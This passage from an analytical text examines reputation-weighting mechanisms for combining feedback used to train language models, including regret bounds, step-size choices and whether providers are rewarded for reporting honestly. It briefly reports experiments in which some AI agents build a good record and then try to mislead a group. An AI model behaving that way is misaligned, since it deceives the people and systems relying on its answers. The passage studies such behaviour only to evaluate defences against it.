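Neither a plain average nor a median uses the outcomes, so both make the same mistake in round 1,000 as in round 1. The median is the middle report when the reports are sorted by size. If the number of reports is even, Hao and Duan use the lower of the two middle reports.

In the example with constant losses, the plain average is 0.567, with a loss of 0.188 per round. The median is Carl's 0.6, with a loss of 0.16. Using only Anna's feedback would give a loss of 0.01. The regret relative to Anna changes as follows.

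| | Regret after 100 rounds | Regret after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 17.8 | 178 |
| Median | 15 | 150 |
| Updated weights (α = 0.1) | 5.3 | 6.2 |

Almost all of the regret from the updated weights accumulates while the system is still identifying the best provider. Hao and Duan prove that, with a suitable step size, the regret grows no faster than the square root of T, whatever the outcomes are.

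Their proof that the median's regret can grow in proportion to T uses the same worst case as their proof for the average. One critic is perfect, and the median's squared error is at least one half in every round. Three critics are enough to produce an error this large. If Anna, the perfect critic, reports 1 and the other two report 0.2 and 0.1, the median is 0.2 and its squared error is 0.64. As with the average, the proof covers only this worst case.

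The two papers disagree on whether people would report honestly to a system that uses the median. Hao and Duan argued in 2024 that they would not. In their analysis, a critic whose report isn't the median gets a weight of zero, so everyone tries to report the same number as everyone else, whatever that number is. If all the others report 0.3, a critic who reports his true belief of 0.8 gets a weight of zero.

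In 2026 Hao and Duan instead stressed that the median has the same regret problem even if everyone reports truthfully. They also cited Hervé Moulin's classical 1980 finding that the median encourages honesty when each person wants the outcome to be as close as possible to his own preference. Their paper's conclusion nevertheless lists the median among the methods that are not truthful.

Both claims about honesty can hold, because they assume different motives. Suppose Ben wants the median to be close to his own 0.2. Any report below Carl's 0.6 leaves the median at 0.6, and a higher report can only push it further away, so he gains nothing by lying. But if Ben wants the system to adopt his report, he can report 0.65, which then becomes the median. The 2024 argument applies only to people who want their reports adopted. The regret argument doesn't depend on motives, so it is the stronger objection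 to the median.

### Tests with simulated critics

In each round of their first experiment, Hao and Duan had a language model write 50 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the model by direct preference optimisation. A program generated the labelers' preferences and the outcomes at random, so neither depended on the text.

One simulation followed five labelers for 100 rounds, and the system gave more weight to the more accurate ones. In another, with 100 labelers, the regret per round fell towards zero with the updated weights but stayed above zero with the average and the median. Hao and Duan don't report whether the summaries improved.

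Their description of the data is also incomplete. They say they drew each preference at random between 0 and 1 and each outcome at random as either 0 or 1. If that were all, every labeler would have the same expected loss of 1/3. The average of 100 such preferences would be close to 0.5 and would lose only about 0.25, so its regret would be negative. Since they report a positive regret, the simulated labelers presumably differed in accuracy in a way they don't explain.

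In their 2026 experiments, Hao and Duan simulated five workers over 500 rounds of 20 prompts. The first worker's belief missed the outcome by at most 0.1, and the others' missed it by about 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The first worker's share of the weight rose from 0.2 to more than 0.9, while the others' shares fell almost to zero. With α = 0.053, the value their theory recommends for five workers and 500 rounds, the first worker's share should pass 0.9 after about 190 rounds.

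This is an easy case for the mechanism because the five workers differ so clearly. One favours the right answer, one is undecided, and three always lean towards the wrong answer, so a method that trusts the majority would fail. Real critics may be much harder to tell apart. Suppose one is right 80% of the time and another 75%, and both state their confidence accurately. Their average losses are 0.16 and 0.1875. With the same α, the better critic would have only about twice the other's weight after 500 rounds.

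Hao and Duan then ran a simulation with 50 workers to compare their mechanism with the median, EM and Hedge, a common online learning rule that multiplies each weight by e^(−α × L). The regret per round fell towards zero for their mechanism but not for the other three.

The result for Hedge is surprising because the two update rules are nearly the same. With α = 0.1, Hedge would have multiplied Ben's weight by 0.938 instead of 0.936. Hao and Duan acknowledge that Hedge also keeps regret to the order of the square root of T if workers are honest, and they attribute its failure to dishonest reports. But Hedge gives workers little reason to lie. With the same α and one prompt per round, a worker who believes 0.9 does best by reporting about 0.907. Such small exaggerations can't explain a regret that never declines. The simulated workers must have misreported by more than was in their interest,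 and Hao and Duan don't say what rule the workers followed.

### A test on a real language model

The only test that measures a language model's answers uses a problem from radio communication. *DeepSense*, by Uvaydov, D'Oro and colleagues, explains that wireless devices sharing a frequency range need to sense large parts of it quickly to find unused bands. Hao and Duan asked GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, whether a band was busy or idle. A device can't observe this directly at the time, but the system can check it later, for example by decoding the messages that confirm a transmission.

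The dataset contains about 500,000 transmissions over four neighbouring channels, recorded with five software-controlled radios. Hao and Duan split it chronologically into 20 rounds, each with 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples. In every round they combined the reports on each band into a label and fine-tuned GPT-2 on these labels. They trained only about 0.3 million added parameters and kept the model's original 124 million fixed.

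The "workers" in this test are radio sensors. Hao and Duan say the dataset includes the sensors' estimates of whether a band is busy, with varying noise and bias. A sensor has no interest in its reputation, so any strategic misreporting must have come from the experimenters' software. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 paper tested the mechanism on human labelers who could gain by misreporting, so this work doesn't establish whether people would respond to the weights as the theory assumes.

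Hao and Duan compared their mechanism with EM, Hedge and the median. They also compared it with a weighted-voting method that Liu and Etesami published in 2025 and a Bayesian estimate of each worker's accuracy, which uses the Beta distribution like the tally in the previous section. Their mechanism had the highest win rate and the median had the second highest with each of four sizes of GPT-2. They show the win rates only as curves and give no numbers in the text, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

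The win rate is also an unusual measure. It is the fraction of test questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly and the original GPT-2 gets wrong, so it leaves out the questions that only the original model answers correctly. If GPT-2 answers half the questions correctly, and after fine-tuning it answers only the other half correctly, the win rate is 50% although its accuracy hasn't changed. Hao and Duan write that fine-tuning with EM or Hedge made the model worse, but a win rate that counts only improvements can't show that.

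Hao and Duan also repeated the test with 15 and 25 workers, although the recordings come from five radios, and they don't explain how they obtained the additional reports. The win rate fell slightly as the number of workers grew, which they attribute to the system needing longer to find the best ones. Even with five workers, 20 rounds leave little time for this. With α = 0.27, the value from their theory for that case, a worker with an average loss of 0.1 would finish with only 1.7 times the weight of one with an average loss of 0.2.

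## What the step size controls

The step size α controls how much a difference in total loss affects providers' relative influence. Under Hao and Duan's update, a provider's weight after many rounds is close to e^(−α × total loss). If one provider's total loss is 2 lower than another's, the first provider's weight is about 2.7 times as large with α = 0.5, but only about 1.1 times as large with α = 0.05.

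A large α removes bad providers quickly, but early leads are often due to luck. Suppose Anna and Carl are the only critics. As before, Anna reports 0.9 for the answer she favours and is right nine times in ten, while Carl reports 0.6 and is right six times in ten. In about one run in twelve, Anna gets at least two of her first five answers wrong. The table shows her share if she gets exactly two wrong and Carl gets one wrong, and her share after 100 rounds in which both perform as usual.

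| Step size α | Anna's share after the unlucky start | Anna's share after 100 typical rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49% | 68% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 99.9% |

With α = 0.05, the bad start hardly matters, but Carl still has almost a third of the influence after 100 rounds. With α = 0.5, Carl soon has almost no influence, but early on he has more than a much better critic.

At α = 1, a critic who once reports 0 when the outcome is 1 permanently has a weight of zero, because no later multiplication can restore it. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) compares influence to money. In each round, a critic bets a fraction α of his share on his report and keeps the rest. If he bet everything, he could lose so much on one inaccurate report that he would need a long time to recover.

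### Deriving the regret bound

Hao and Duan prove an upper bound on the regret and choose the α that minimizes this bound. The proof assumes honest reports and tracks W, the sum of all weights, which starts at N.

1. W can't fall below the best provider's own weight, which is a product of factors 1 − α × L, where L is his loss in a round. If α is below 1/2, the logarithm of each factor is at least −αL − α²L², and L² is at most 1. After T rounds, therefore, ln W ≥ −α × best − α²T, where "best" is the best provider's total loss.
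2. W shrinks when influential providers do badly. Let A be the average loss in a round, weighted by the providers' shares. Hao and Duan show that the round multiplies W by at most e^(−αA + α²/8). After T rounds, ln W ≤ ln N − α × mix + α²T/8, where "mix" is the sum of A over all rounds.
3. The lower limit on ln W can't exceed the upper one, so −α × best − α²T ≤ ln N − α × mix + α²T/8. Rearranging and dividing by α gives mix − best ≤ ln N / α + 9αT/8.
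4. The squared error of an average report is never larger than the average of the squared errors. If two equally weighted critics report 0.9 and 0.2 and the outcome is 1, their average loss is 0.325, but the combined report of 0.55 loses only 0.2025. The system's total loss is therefore at most "mix", and the regret obeys the same limit:

regret ≤ ln N / α + 9αT/8

The term ln N / α is the price of learning slowly who is good, and 9αT/8 is the price of overreacting in every round. A larger α lowers one and raises the other, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. This happens at

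α = (2/3) × √(2 ln N / T)

where the bound is 3 × √(T ln N / 2). The condition that α stays below 1/2 is easy to meet. With five providers, it holds from the sixth round on.

The proof can be slightly shorter. In step 2, the round multiplies W by exactly 1 − αA, which is at most e^(−αA), so the α²/8 term is unnecessary. Without it, the best step size is √(ln N / T) and the bound is 2 × √(T ln N), about 6% smaller. Freeman and colleagues prove this smaller bound for a related rule that updates the shares directly.

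### What the bound is worth in practice

The following values are for five providers.

| Rounds T | Best α | Bound on total regret | Bound per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.267 | 12 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.053 | 60 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 269 | 0.027 |

A system that ignores all feedback and always reports 0.5 loses 0.25 per round, so its regret is at most 0.25 per round. The regret bound for the 20 rounds of Hao and Duan's test on radio data is 0.60, which is therefore worthless. With five providers, the bound drops below 0.25 only after 116 rounds, or more than two years of weekly updates.

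The number of providers matters much less than the number of rounds. Increasing the providers from five to 50 raises the best α for 500 rounds from 0.053 to 0.083 and the bound from 60 to 94. Hao and Duan explain that with more providers there are more inaccurate ones to remove, so the platform should punish errors harder. With more rounds, it can lower scores more gradually. In their simulations with 5 to 25 workers, the regret per round fell towards zero in every case, but more slowly when there were more workers.

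T counts rounds, not prompts, so a platform can improve its guarantee by updating more often. If Hao and Duan's five-worker simulation had updated the weights after each of the 20 prompts in a round, T would have been 10,000 instead of 500, and the guarantee 0.027 per prompt instead of 0.12. In the radio test, updating after every 1,000 training examples would have made 400 rounds and lowered the guarantee from 0.60 to 0.13. Updating the weights doesn't require retraining the language model, but the outcomes must arrive in time for each update.

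The bound is also of little use for predicting typical regret, because it covers the worst possible sequence of losses. With honest reports, the regret in the five-worker simulation should be about 17, less than a third of the bound.

The recommended α is cautious for the same reason. Step 1 replaces L² with 1, as if even the best provider were completely wrong in every round. If the best of five critics is as good as Anna, his squared loss averages 0.066. With this figure, the shorter version of the proof gives a best α of 0.22 for 500 rounds and a bound of 14.5. A platform can't know this figure beforehand, but if it has good reason to expect at least one accurate provider, it can use a larger α than the formula gives.

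Step 4 loosens the bound even more, because it ignores the benefit of averaging. Freeman and colleagues cite a result by Kivinen and Warmuth for Hedge, the rule that multiplies weights by e^(−α × L). With squared error, averaged reports and a well-chosen α, Hedge's regret is at most a constant multiple of ln N, however many rounds there are. Setting α to 1/2 gives a limit of 2 ln N, or about 3.2 for five providers. However, this regret is measured against what the providers report, and Hedge gives them more reason to exaggerate as α grows.

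### How fast a better newcomer catches up

Suppose Carl is an established critic with an average loss of 0.24. Dora joins with a tenth of his weight and an average loss of 0.14. Each round multiplies the ratio of her expected weight to his by at least e^(0.1α). Hao and Duan conclude that a better newcomer overtakes an incumbent within

ln(weight ratio) / (α × accuracy gap)

rounds, where the accuracy gap is the difference between their average losses. With α = 0.053, the value for five providers and 500 rounds, Dora needs up to ln 10 / (0.053 × 0.1), or about 430 rounds. With weekly rounds, that is more than eight years, and at the end of it she has only drawn level with Carl.

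Hao and Duan nevertheless claim that the mechanism adapts quickly to good newcomers. They correctly point out that the time to catch up grows only with the logarithm of the weight ratio, so a newcomer who starts with a hundredth of Carl's weight needs twice as long as Dora rather than ten times as long. But that is 860 rounds, and they chose α for 500 rounds. They also cite the five-worker simulation and a similar one in which the system consults one worker at a time and the best worker's share reaches nearly 0.8. All workers in these simulations start in round 1 with equal weights, so nobody has to catch up. The best worker's average loss is also about 0.25 below that of the next best. Even with that advantage, a newcomer at a tenth of the incumbent's weight might need 174 rounds.

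The claim holds better for very long runs. The recommended α shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so the time to catch up grows with √T and takes up a smaller share of a longer run. Over 50,000 rounds, Dora would need about 4,300 rounds to catch up, or 9% of the run. Over 20 rounds, she would need about 86, so the run would end before she caught up.

The platform can shorten the wait by choosing a higher starting weight. If Dora starts with half of Carl's weight, she needs at most 130 rounds. But a higher starting weight also helps bad newcomers.

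### When an established provider gets better or worse

Hao and Duan add that "by symmetry" the same formula applies when any worker becomes more accurate than the previous leader. It does, but the weight ratio then depends on how long the previous leader has been ahead, so it can't be chosen freely.

Suppose Anna loses 0.1 per round and Carl loses 0.2 for 250 rounds, and then they swap loss rates. With α = 0.053, Anna's weight is 3.8 times Carl's at the swap, and Carl needs another 250 rounds to draw level. A larger α doesn't shorten this time, because it increases Anna's lead and speeds up Carl's recovery by the same factor. Under this rule, only total losses matter, so an old mistake counts as much as a recent one.

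The problem doesn't show up in the regret. After 500 rounds, Anna and Carl have each lost 75 in total. The average of their losses, weighted by share, also adds up to 75, because the system keeps following Anna in the second half, when Carl is better. The system's regret is therefore zero or less, even though switching from Anna to Carl at the right moment would have reduced the total loss to 50. Regret compares the system with the best single provider over the whole period, which is a poor standard if the best provider changes.

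### When nobody knows the number of rounds

The formula for α requires T, but a platform rarely knows how long it will collect feedback. The usual solution is the doubling trick. The system plans for a short period, and when that period ends, it resets all weights and plans for one twice as long. With five providers and a first period of 16 rounds, the plan looks like this.

| Period | Rounds | α | Bound on regret |
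|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.30 | 11 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.21 | 15 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.15 | 22 |
| 4 | 128 | 0.11 | 30 |
| 5 | 256 | 0.07 | 43 |

The bounds add up to 121 over 496 rounds, compared with 60 if the system had known the number of rounds from the start. Freeman and colleagues note that the trick raises the regret by only a constant factor. For bounds that grow with the square root of the number of rounds, this factor is at most about 2.4 if the last period is completed.

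The trick is less attractive when the weights belong to people, because every reset takes away the influence good critics have earned and restores what bad ones have lost. Resets do help when a critic's accuracy changes, since Carl no longer has to make up for losses from an earlier period. But the periods keep getting longer, so resets become less frequent.

### Scores that forget gradually

A moving average forgets a little in every round. The system moves the old score a fraction α of the way towards the latest result:

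new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × result

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a score with α = 0.15 as a simple comparison method. The paper studies groups of AI agents that answer the same question and combine their answers, giving more weight to agents that have done well before. Every agent starts at 0.5, and after each task the system adds a new result based on a small language model's estimate of the answer's quality. With this α, a result from ten tasks ago counts only 20% as much as the latest one.

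With a fixed α, the score also never settles on one value. If a critic is right 80% of the time, independently in each round, his score with α = 0.15 typically differs from 0.80 by 0.11, even after a thousand answers. That makes the score about as reliable as a plain average of his last 12 answers. With α = 0.02, the score is as steady as an average of 99 answers, but it takes much longer to fall if he becomes careless.

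The Beta count from the earlier section on honest mistakes behaves in the opposite way because its step shrinks with each answer, to 1/(n + 3) after n answers. The table compares the two on eight good answers followed by four bad ones. The last column uses a larger step for bad answers than for good ones.

| | Fixed step of 0.15 | Beta count | 0.08 up, 0.30 down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
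| After 8 good answers | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| After 1 bad answer | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| After 2 bad answers | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| After 4 bad answers | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Same answers, bad ones first | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The Beta count gives 0.64 in either order, while the moving average gives 0.45 or 0.80. If the critic became careless after his eighth answer, 0.45 is the better warning. If he has always been right about two thirds of the time and the order is due to chance, 0.64 is closer to the truth. Twelve answers are too few to tell which is the case, so the choice of rule depends on how often the platform expects people to change.

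The difference grows as the record gets longer. After 80 good answers, four bad ones lower the Beta count from 0.99 to 0.94 and the moving average from 1.00 to 0.52. Yamagata and colleagues' method compromises between the two by letting its step shrink, but not below about 0.02.

Hao and Duan's method could also be modified to discount old losses. Suppose the system raises every weight to the power 0.99 before each update, so that the effect of old losses fades by 1% per round. After Anna and Carl swap, Carl takes the lead within 69 rounds, however long Anna was ahead. But the discounting also keeps leads small. With α = 0.053 and a gap of 0.1, the better critic's weight never exceeds 1.7 times the other's. With α = 0.5, it can exceed 200 times the other's, so a system that discounts old losses needs a larger step size. Hao and Duan's proofs don't cover this variant.

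Zhang and colleagues compared the Beta count with the moving average in an experiment. In each run, ten agents worked through 100 tasks, and three of them tried to mislead the group. Under attack, the group labeled emotions in short texts exactly right in 19.6% of cases with the Beta count and 19.0% with the moving average. On mathematics problems, the Beta count had the highest accuracy under attack of the seven comparison methods, at 54.4%. Forgetting brought no visible advantage, but there was little opportunity for one to appear, because the misleading agents behaved well for the first 30 tasks in only two of the seven kinds of attack. The methods also differed slightly in how they handled badly formatted answers, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the differences in results were statistically significant.

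Yu avoids setting some parameters of this kind by hand. In his model, an agent learns from experience how much weight to give its own observations and the testimony of others. A platform could try to learn α the same way, although the learning procedure would need its own step size.

### Different steps for good and bad results

MiniRep, Zhang and colleagues' full system, keeps two quality records for each agent. The long-term record starts as if the agent had already completed 12 tasks with a quality of 0.30, and its step size is 1/(13 + n), where n is the number of tasks the agent has actually completed. The recent record moves toward the quality of the latest task, closing 0.30 of the gap when that quality is lower than the record and 0.08 when it is higher. An agent whose recent record falls below its long-term record loses influence on the next task.

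Unequal steps defend against agents that build up a reputation to abuse it. In the table above, one bad answer cancels most of the gain from eight good ones. When agents attacked after 30 honest programming tasks, MiniRep beat the best comparison method in five of eight settings and tied in two. MiniRep also checks every new answer before counting it, so the result doesn't show how much the unequal steps contributed.

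A score with unequal steps no longer measures average quality. Someone whose answers always have a quality of 0.8 ends up with a score of 0.8. Someone who is perfect 80% of the time and useless otherwise has the same average quality but a score that hovers around 0.52. This may suit a platform where a few bad answers are especially harmful.

Unequal steps also give human critics a reason to misreport. Suppose a critic has a score of 0.8, believes "yes" has a 0.8 probability of being correct, and gets a quality of 1 minus his squared error. If he reports 0.8, his score drops by 0.016 on average. If he reports 0.6, it drops by only 0.007, because it falls less when he is wrong. Squared error is a proper loss, but it makes honest reporting his best strategy only if the score responds equally to gains and losses.

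## When honest reporting earns the most reputation

The simplest strategic provider wants the highest possible score after the next outcome. He doesn't plan further ahead or care what the system learns from him, so whether he reports his belief depends only on how the system turns reports and outcomes into scores.

Under the stepwise rule that Hao and Duan use as a warning, a worker usually doesn't earn the most reputation by reporting honestly. In the earlier example, a worker with a belief of 0.6 doubled his expected weight by reporting 0.8 or more. For any belief b, a report of 0.8 or more earns b on average, a report of 0.2 or less earns 1 − b, and a report of exactly 0.5 earns 0.5. Every other report earns less than at least one of these. Everyone with a belief above 0.5 therefore does best by reporting at least 0.8, so the platform can't tell someone who is 55% sure from someone who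 is 95% sure.

### Proper losses

Proper losses, whose expected value is lowest for an honest report, avoid this problem. The proof that the squared error is one of them takes two lines. A provider with belief b who reports p expects a loss of

b × (1 − p)² + (1 − b) × p²
= (p − b)² + b × (1 − b)

His report affects only the term (p − b)², which is zero if he is honest and positive otherwise. The other term, b × (1 − b), comes from his uncertainty. A critic with a belief of 0.6 expects a loss of 0.24 if he reports 0.6, 0.25 if he reports 0.7 and 0.40 if he reports 1.

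The expected weight a critic loses by lying grows with the square of the lie, so small lies are barely penalized. With a step size of α = 0.1, shifting a report by 0.1 lowers the expected weight by 0.001. Honest people who round their beliefs carelessly therefore lose little, but the penalty also does little to deter a critic who has another reason to shade his reports slightly.

Like the squared error, the logarithmic loss is proper. It is −ln of the probability that the report gave to the actual outcome. The loss has no upper limit, so the factor 1 − α × loss could turn a weight negative. Roughgarden and Schrijvers therefore allow only bounded losses.

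### Why absolute error pushes reports to 0 or 1

The absolute error, the plain distance between report and outcome, looks just as reasonable as the squared error. At the time of their paper, according to Roughgarden and Schrijvers, FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by this measure. But the expected absolute error is

b × (1 − p) + (1 − b) × p = b + p × (1 − 2b)

The average loss is a straight line in the report p, so it is lowest at one end. A provider with a belief above 0.5 minimizes it by reporting 1, and one with a belief below 0.5 minimizes it by reporting 0. For a provider with a belief of 0.6, the average loss is 0.48 for honestly reporting 0.6 and 0.40 for reporting 1.

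In Roughgarden and Schrijvers' example, one expert believes outcome 1 has a probability of 0.49 and another believes it has a probability of 1. Their average belief, 0.745, favours outcome 1. But under absolute error they report 0 and 1, so the system has to break a tie.

A platform could try to avoid the problem by updating the weights with a proper loss and using absolute error only to measure its own performance. Absolute error might be a good measure if the system picks an answer at random, with the combined report as the probability of picking "yes", because it then equals the chance of picking the wrong answer. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that this approach doesn't work in the worst case, as the following example illustrates.

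Suppose the outcomes alternate between 1 and 0 for 800 rounds. Ben always reports 0.5, Anna always reports 0 and Carl always reports 1, and all three are honest. Each has a total absolute error of 400, but Ben's squared errors add up to only 200, while Anna's and Carl's add up to 400 each. With α = 0.05, Ben ends up with more than 30,000 times the weight of Anna or Carl. For the next 200 rounds, the outcome is always 0. Anna still reports 0, but Carl switches to 0.5 and Ben switches to 1. The system follows Ben almost to the end, and its total absolute error reaches about 590, while Anna's is still 400.

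The regret is therefore about 190 after 1,000 rounds, and it grows at least tenfold if both phases are ten times as long. The same sequence is harmless when measured in squared error, since the system loses about 380 in total while Anna and Ben each lose 400. The problem comes from rewarding people by one measure and judging the system by another.

The theorem covers systems that predict from the weighted reports and multiply each weight by a factor that depends only on that provider's report and the outcome. For absolute error, no truthful system of this kind can guarantee that the regret per round vanishes. An untruthful update doesn't help if either every belief has a single best report that changes continuously with the belief, or a higher belief sometimes doesn't lead to a higher report. The usual updates meet one of these conditions. If providers were always honest, averaging their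 reports with suitable weights would make the regret per round vanish even under absolute error, so the failure results from their selfishness.

One of Roughgarden and Schrijvers's truthful systems, which uses the Brier score (a rescaled squared error) and rounds combined reports near 0 or 1, has at most about 2.62 times the best expert's total loss in the long run. In their simulation, ten experts alternated at random between well-informed and misinformed periods, and the truthful rules did far better than this bound. Their absolute error was about 2% above the best expert's after 10,000 rounds and only 0.3% above after 200,000. The standard update with absolute error was still 14% above, because under it the simulated experts rounded every belief to 0 or 1. Accounting for incentives thus made a large difference in an ordinary case, even though no solution is perfect in the worst case.

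### Turning the loss into a weight

Even with a proper loss, the system can still reward dishonest reports, depending on how it converts the loss into a weight. Suppose it multiplies the old weight by a factor that depends on the report and the outcome. Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that honesty maximises the expected weight for every belief exactly when the factor is itself a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is highest at p = b.

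The standard factor, 1 − α × L, passes this test if L is the squared error. Its expected value is

1 − α × [(p − b)² + b × (1 − b)]

The step size scales the penalty but doesn't change which report is best. Hao and Duan use this calculation to prove that their mechanism is truthful. The calculation also works for a batch of prompts, since each report affects only its own term in the average.

Hedge, which multiplies the weight by e^(−αL), is different. The expected weight is then proportional to

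b × e^(−α(1 − p)²) + (1 − b) × e^(−αp²)

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero and rearranging gives

odds(p) = odds(b) × e^(α(2p − 1))

where odds(p) means p / (1 − p). If b is above 0.5, the last factor is above 1, so the best report is higher than the belief. If b is below 0.5, the best report is lower. With a belief of 0.6, a provider should report about 0.63 at α = 0.5 and 0.602 at α = 0.05. Only someone with a belief of exactly 0, 0.5 or 1 has no reason to exaggerate.

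Exaggeration helps the provider because the exponential curve flattens out. Each additional unit of loss lowers the weight by less than the previous one, so he gains by accepting a larger loss when he is wrong in exchange for a smaller one when he is right. For small α, the exaggeration is about α × b × (1 − b) × (2b − 1), which never exceeds a tenth of α.

Hao and Duan prove that Hedge isn't truthful, but they don't calculate the size of the lie. At α = 0.5, reporting 0.63 instead of 0.6 raises the expected weight by 0.0003. At α = 0.05, the gain from the best lie is about a thousand times smaller. People would notice an incentive this small only if a computer worked out the best report for them.

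Whether a provider should report honestly also depends on how he values his weight. If halving it always hurts him equally, whether from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.1 to 0.05, he cares about its logarithm. Hedge lowers this logarithm by exactly α × L, so he should be honest. But under the standard update with α = 0.5, he should report 0.578 when he believes 0.6, to guard against a large drop. Hao and Duan note that their proof holds if a worker's benefit is any increasing function of his expected total weight. They describe the case where his benefit is a nonlinear function of the weights themselves, as it is for this provider, as inherently difficult.

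### When providers work together

A group can also coordinate its reports. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that a truthful weight update stays truthful for groups that want to maximise the sum of their members' expected weights, where each member's expected weight is based on that member's own belief. Anna's lie would lower the weight she expects and wouldn't change the weight Ben expects, so it can't raise the sum.

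This protection fails if the members can share what they earn from their weights. Suppose Anna believes 0.9 and Ben 0.2, and both have a weight of 1. If they report honestly, their squared errors total 0.65 when the outcome is 1 and 0.85 when it is 0. If both report the average, 0.55, the totals are 0.405 and 0.605. The total is 0.245 lower after either outcome, so their joint weight is certain to be higher. If the platform pays in proportion to weight, they can agree on payments between them that leave both better off whatever the outcome.

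The combined report barely changes in that round, because the system would have calculated 0.55 from two equally weighted honest reports. The damage comes later, since identical reports give the system no way to learn that Anna is better than Ben. Two critics can do this without understanding the mathematics, by comparing their answers and agreeing on one in the middle.

### Influence is a share, not a weight

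All these results about honesty assume that a provider wants to maximise his stored weight. Freeman and colleagues object that a provider who wants influence should maximise his share of the total weight instead. With this objective, honest reporting is no longer always his best strategy under the standard update, even with squared error.

Their example has a provider with a belief of 0.5, while all others report 0. Suppose there are three providers, all with a weight of 1, and α = 0.1. If the outcome is 1, the other two have a loss of 1 each and their combined weight falls to 1.8. If the outcome is 0, it stays at 2. The provider's expected share is therefore

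0.5 × w₁ / (w₁ + 1.8) + 0.5 × w₀ / (w₀ + 2)

where w₁ = 1 − 0.1 × (1 − p)² is his new weight if the outcome is 1, and w₀ = 1 − 0.1 × p² is his new weight if it is 0. A little weight is worth more when the others have less, so he should try harder to do well if the outcome is 1. His best report is about 0.508.

The general condition for the best report is

odds(p) = odds(b) × (S₁ / S₀) × (W₀ / W₁)²

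S is the others' combined weight after the update, W is everyone's combined weight, and the small number is the outcome. In the example, the two fractions multiply to 1.033, which turns even odds into a probability of 0.508. The table compares this lie with the one Hedge encourages when a provider wants only a high weight.

| Step size α | Hedge: best report for a belief of 0.6 | Gain in expected weight | Standard update: best report for a belief of 0.5 | Gain in expected share |
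|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.602 | 0.0000003 | 0.504 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.1 | 0.605 | 0.000002 | 0.508 | 0.000002 |
| 0.5 | 0.631 | 0.0003 | 0.533 | 0.0002 |

Under expectation-maximisation a critic gains by copying the majority, but here he gains by moving slightly away from the others, because he benefits most from the outcomes that hurt them. To do this, he has to know or guess what they will report. Freeman and colleagues count this among the drawbacks of an untruthful rule, since providers must think about one another as well as about the question.

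Critics who can only choose between two responses can't report 0.508, so the incentive changes their choice only if they are almost undecided. If reports in the same example are limited to 0 and 1, a critic should choose 1 whenever his belief exceeds 0.491 at α = 0.1, or 0.444 at α = 0.5. Only critics with beliefs between that threshold and 0.5 should pick the response they think is less likely to be better.

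### What this means for Hao and Duan's mechanism

Hao and Duan named influence as the labelers' motive in 2024, and the 2026 version adds payment. But the proof of honesty in both papers is about the sum of a labeler's weights, while his influence on the combined report depends on his share of the total weight. The proof therefore doesn't cover a labeler who wants influence.

The proof applies to providers who want money if each earns a fixed amount per unit of weight. If they instead split a fixed budget in proportion to their weights, each provider's income depends on his share of the total weight, and Freeman and colleagues' objection applies.

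The practical damage is small when α is small. As long as a provider can't end the round with more weight than all the others together, the odds of his best report differ from the odds of his belief by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − α). In Hao and Duan's simulation with five workers, α was 0.053, so the best report for a worker with a belief of 0.5 would be at most 0.514. If the other four reported 0, his best report would be 0.508, and he would gain less than a millionth in expected share. In the 20-round radio test, their formula gives an α of about 0.27, and the same worker's best report would be about 0.54.

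This weakens the contrast that Hao and Duan draw between their mechanism, which they call truthful, and Hedge, which they say is not. Once providers care about influence, the profitable lies under the two rules are about equally small. A platform that can tolerate these lies has little reason to reject Hedge for being untruthful.

Even with a small step size, some rules reward dishonest reports. Freeman and colleagues also examine gradient descent, which shifts the shares in the direction that would have reduced the squared error of the combined report. Suppose ten providers have equal shares, nine report 0 and the tenth believes 0.6. With a step size of 0.05, he expects a share of 0.128 if he reports 0.6 and 0.141 if he reports 1. His honest report would raise the combined report only to 0.06, so he gains by exaggerating to bring it closer to 0.6. Reducing the step size shrinks his gain,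 but his best report is still 1.

### The Weighted-Score Update

Freeman and colleagues repair the standard update by changing the shares directly. Their Weighted-Score Update is

new π = π × (1 − α × (L − A))

where L is the provider's own loss and A is the average loss of all providers, weighted by their shares. A provider who does better than this average gains share, and one who does worse loses it. The shares always add up to 1, so the system never has to divide by their sum.

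The standard update multiplies a share by (1 − αL) / (1 − αA). Dividing by a number that depends on the outcome causes the incentive problem, so the new rule adds αA instead. For small α, the two factors differ only by an amount on the order of α². In the traffic example with an honest Carl and α = 0.1, the two rules give the same shares to three decimals after one round. If the same losses recur for 100 rounds, Anna has about 82% under either rule.

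The idea comes from wagering mechanisms, which let people bet on their forecasts without risk to the organiser. Lambert and colleagues introduced the version used here in 2008. Each person states a probability and puts down a stake. The organiser then pays out exactly the total staked, giving more to those whose forecasts had a loss below the average. In the Weighted-Score Update, each provider's stake is a fraction α of his share.

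In the traffic example, each critic stakes 0.0333, a tenth of their share. Anna gets back 0.042, Carl 0.037 and Ben 0.021. These amounts add up to 0.1, the total of the three stakes.

A provider's loss enters the formula twice, because it is also part of the average. Each additional unit of loss lowers his factor by α and raises it by α × π, so his share changes by −α × π × (1 − π), whatever the outcome and whatever the other providers report. He therefore does best by minimising his expected loss. Because the loss is proper, he does this by reporting his belief, and he doesn't need to know what anyone else will report. The argument works for any proper loss between 0 and 1.

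It also gives the expected cost of a lie, which for squared error is

α × π × (1 − π) × (p − b)²

With α = 0.1 and a share of one third, a provider who believes 0.6 and reports 1 lowers his expected share by 0.0036. With a share of 99%, he lowers it by only 0.00016. Honest reporting still maximizes his expected share, but the update offers the least protection against other motives when one provider has nearly all the influence, which is when his honesty matters most.

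### The regret bound

The proof of the regret bound is shorter than the proof for the standard update because it tracks only the best provider's share.

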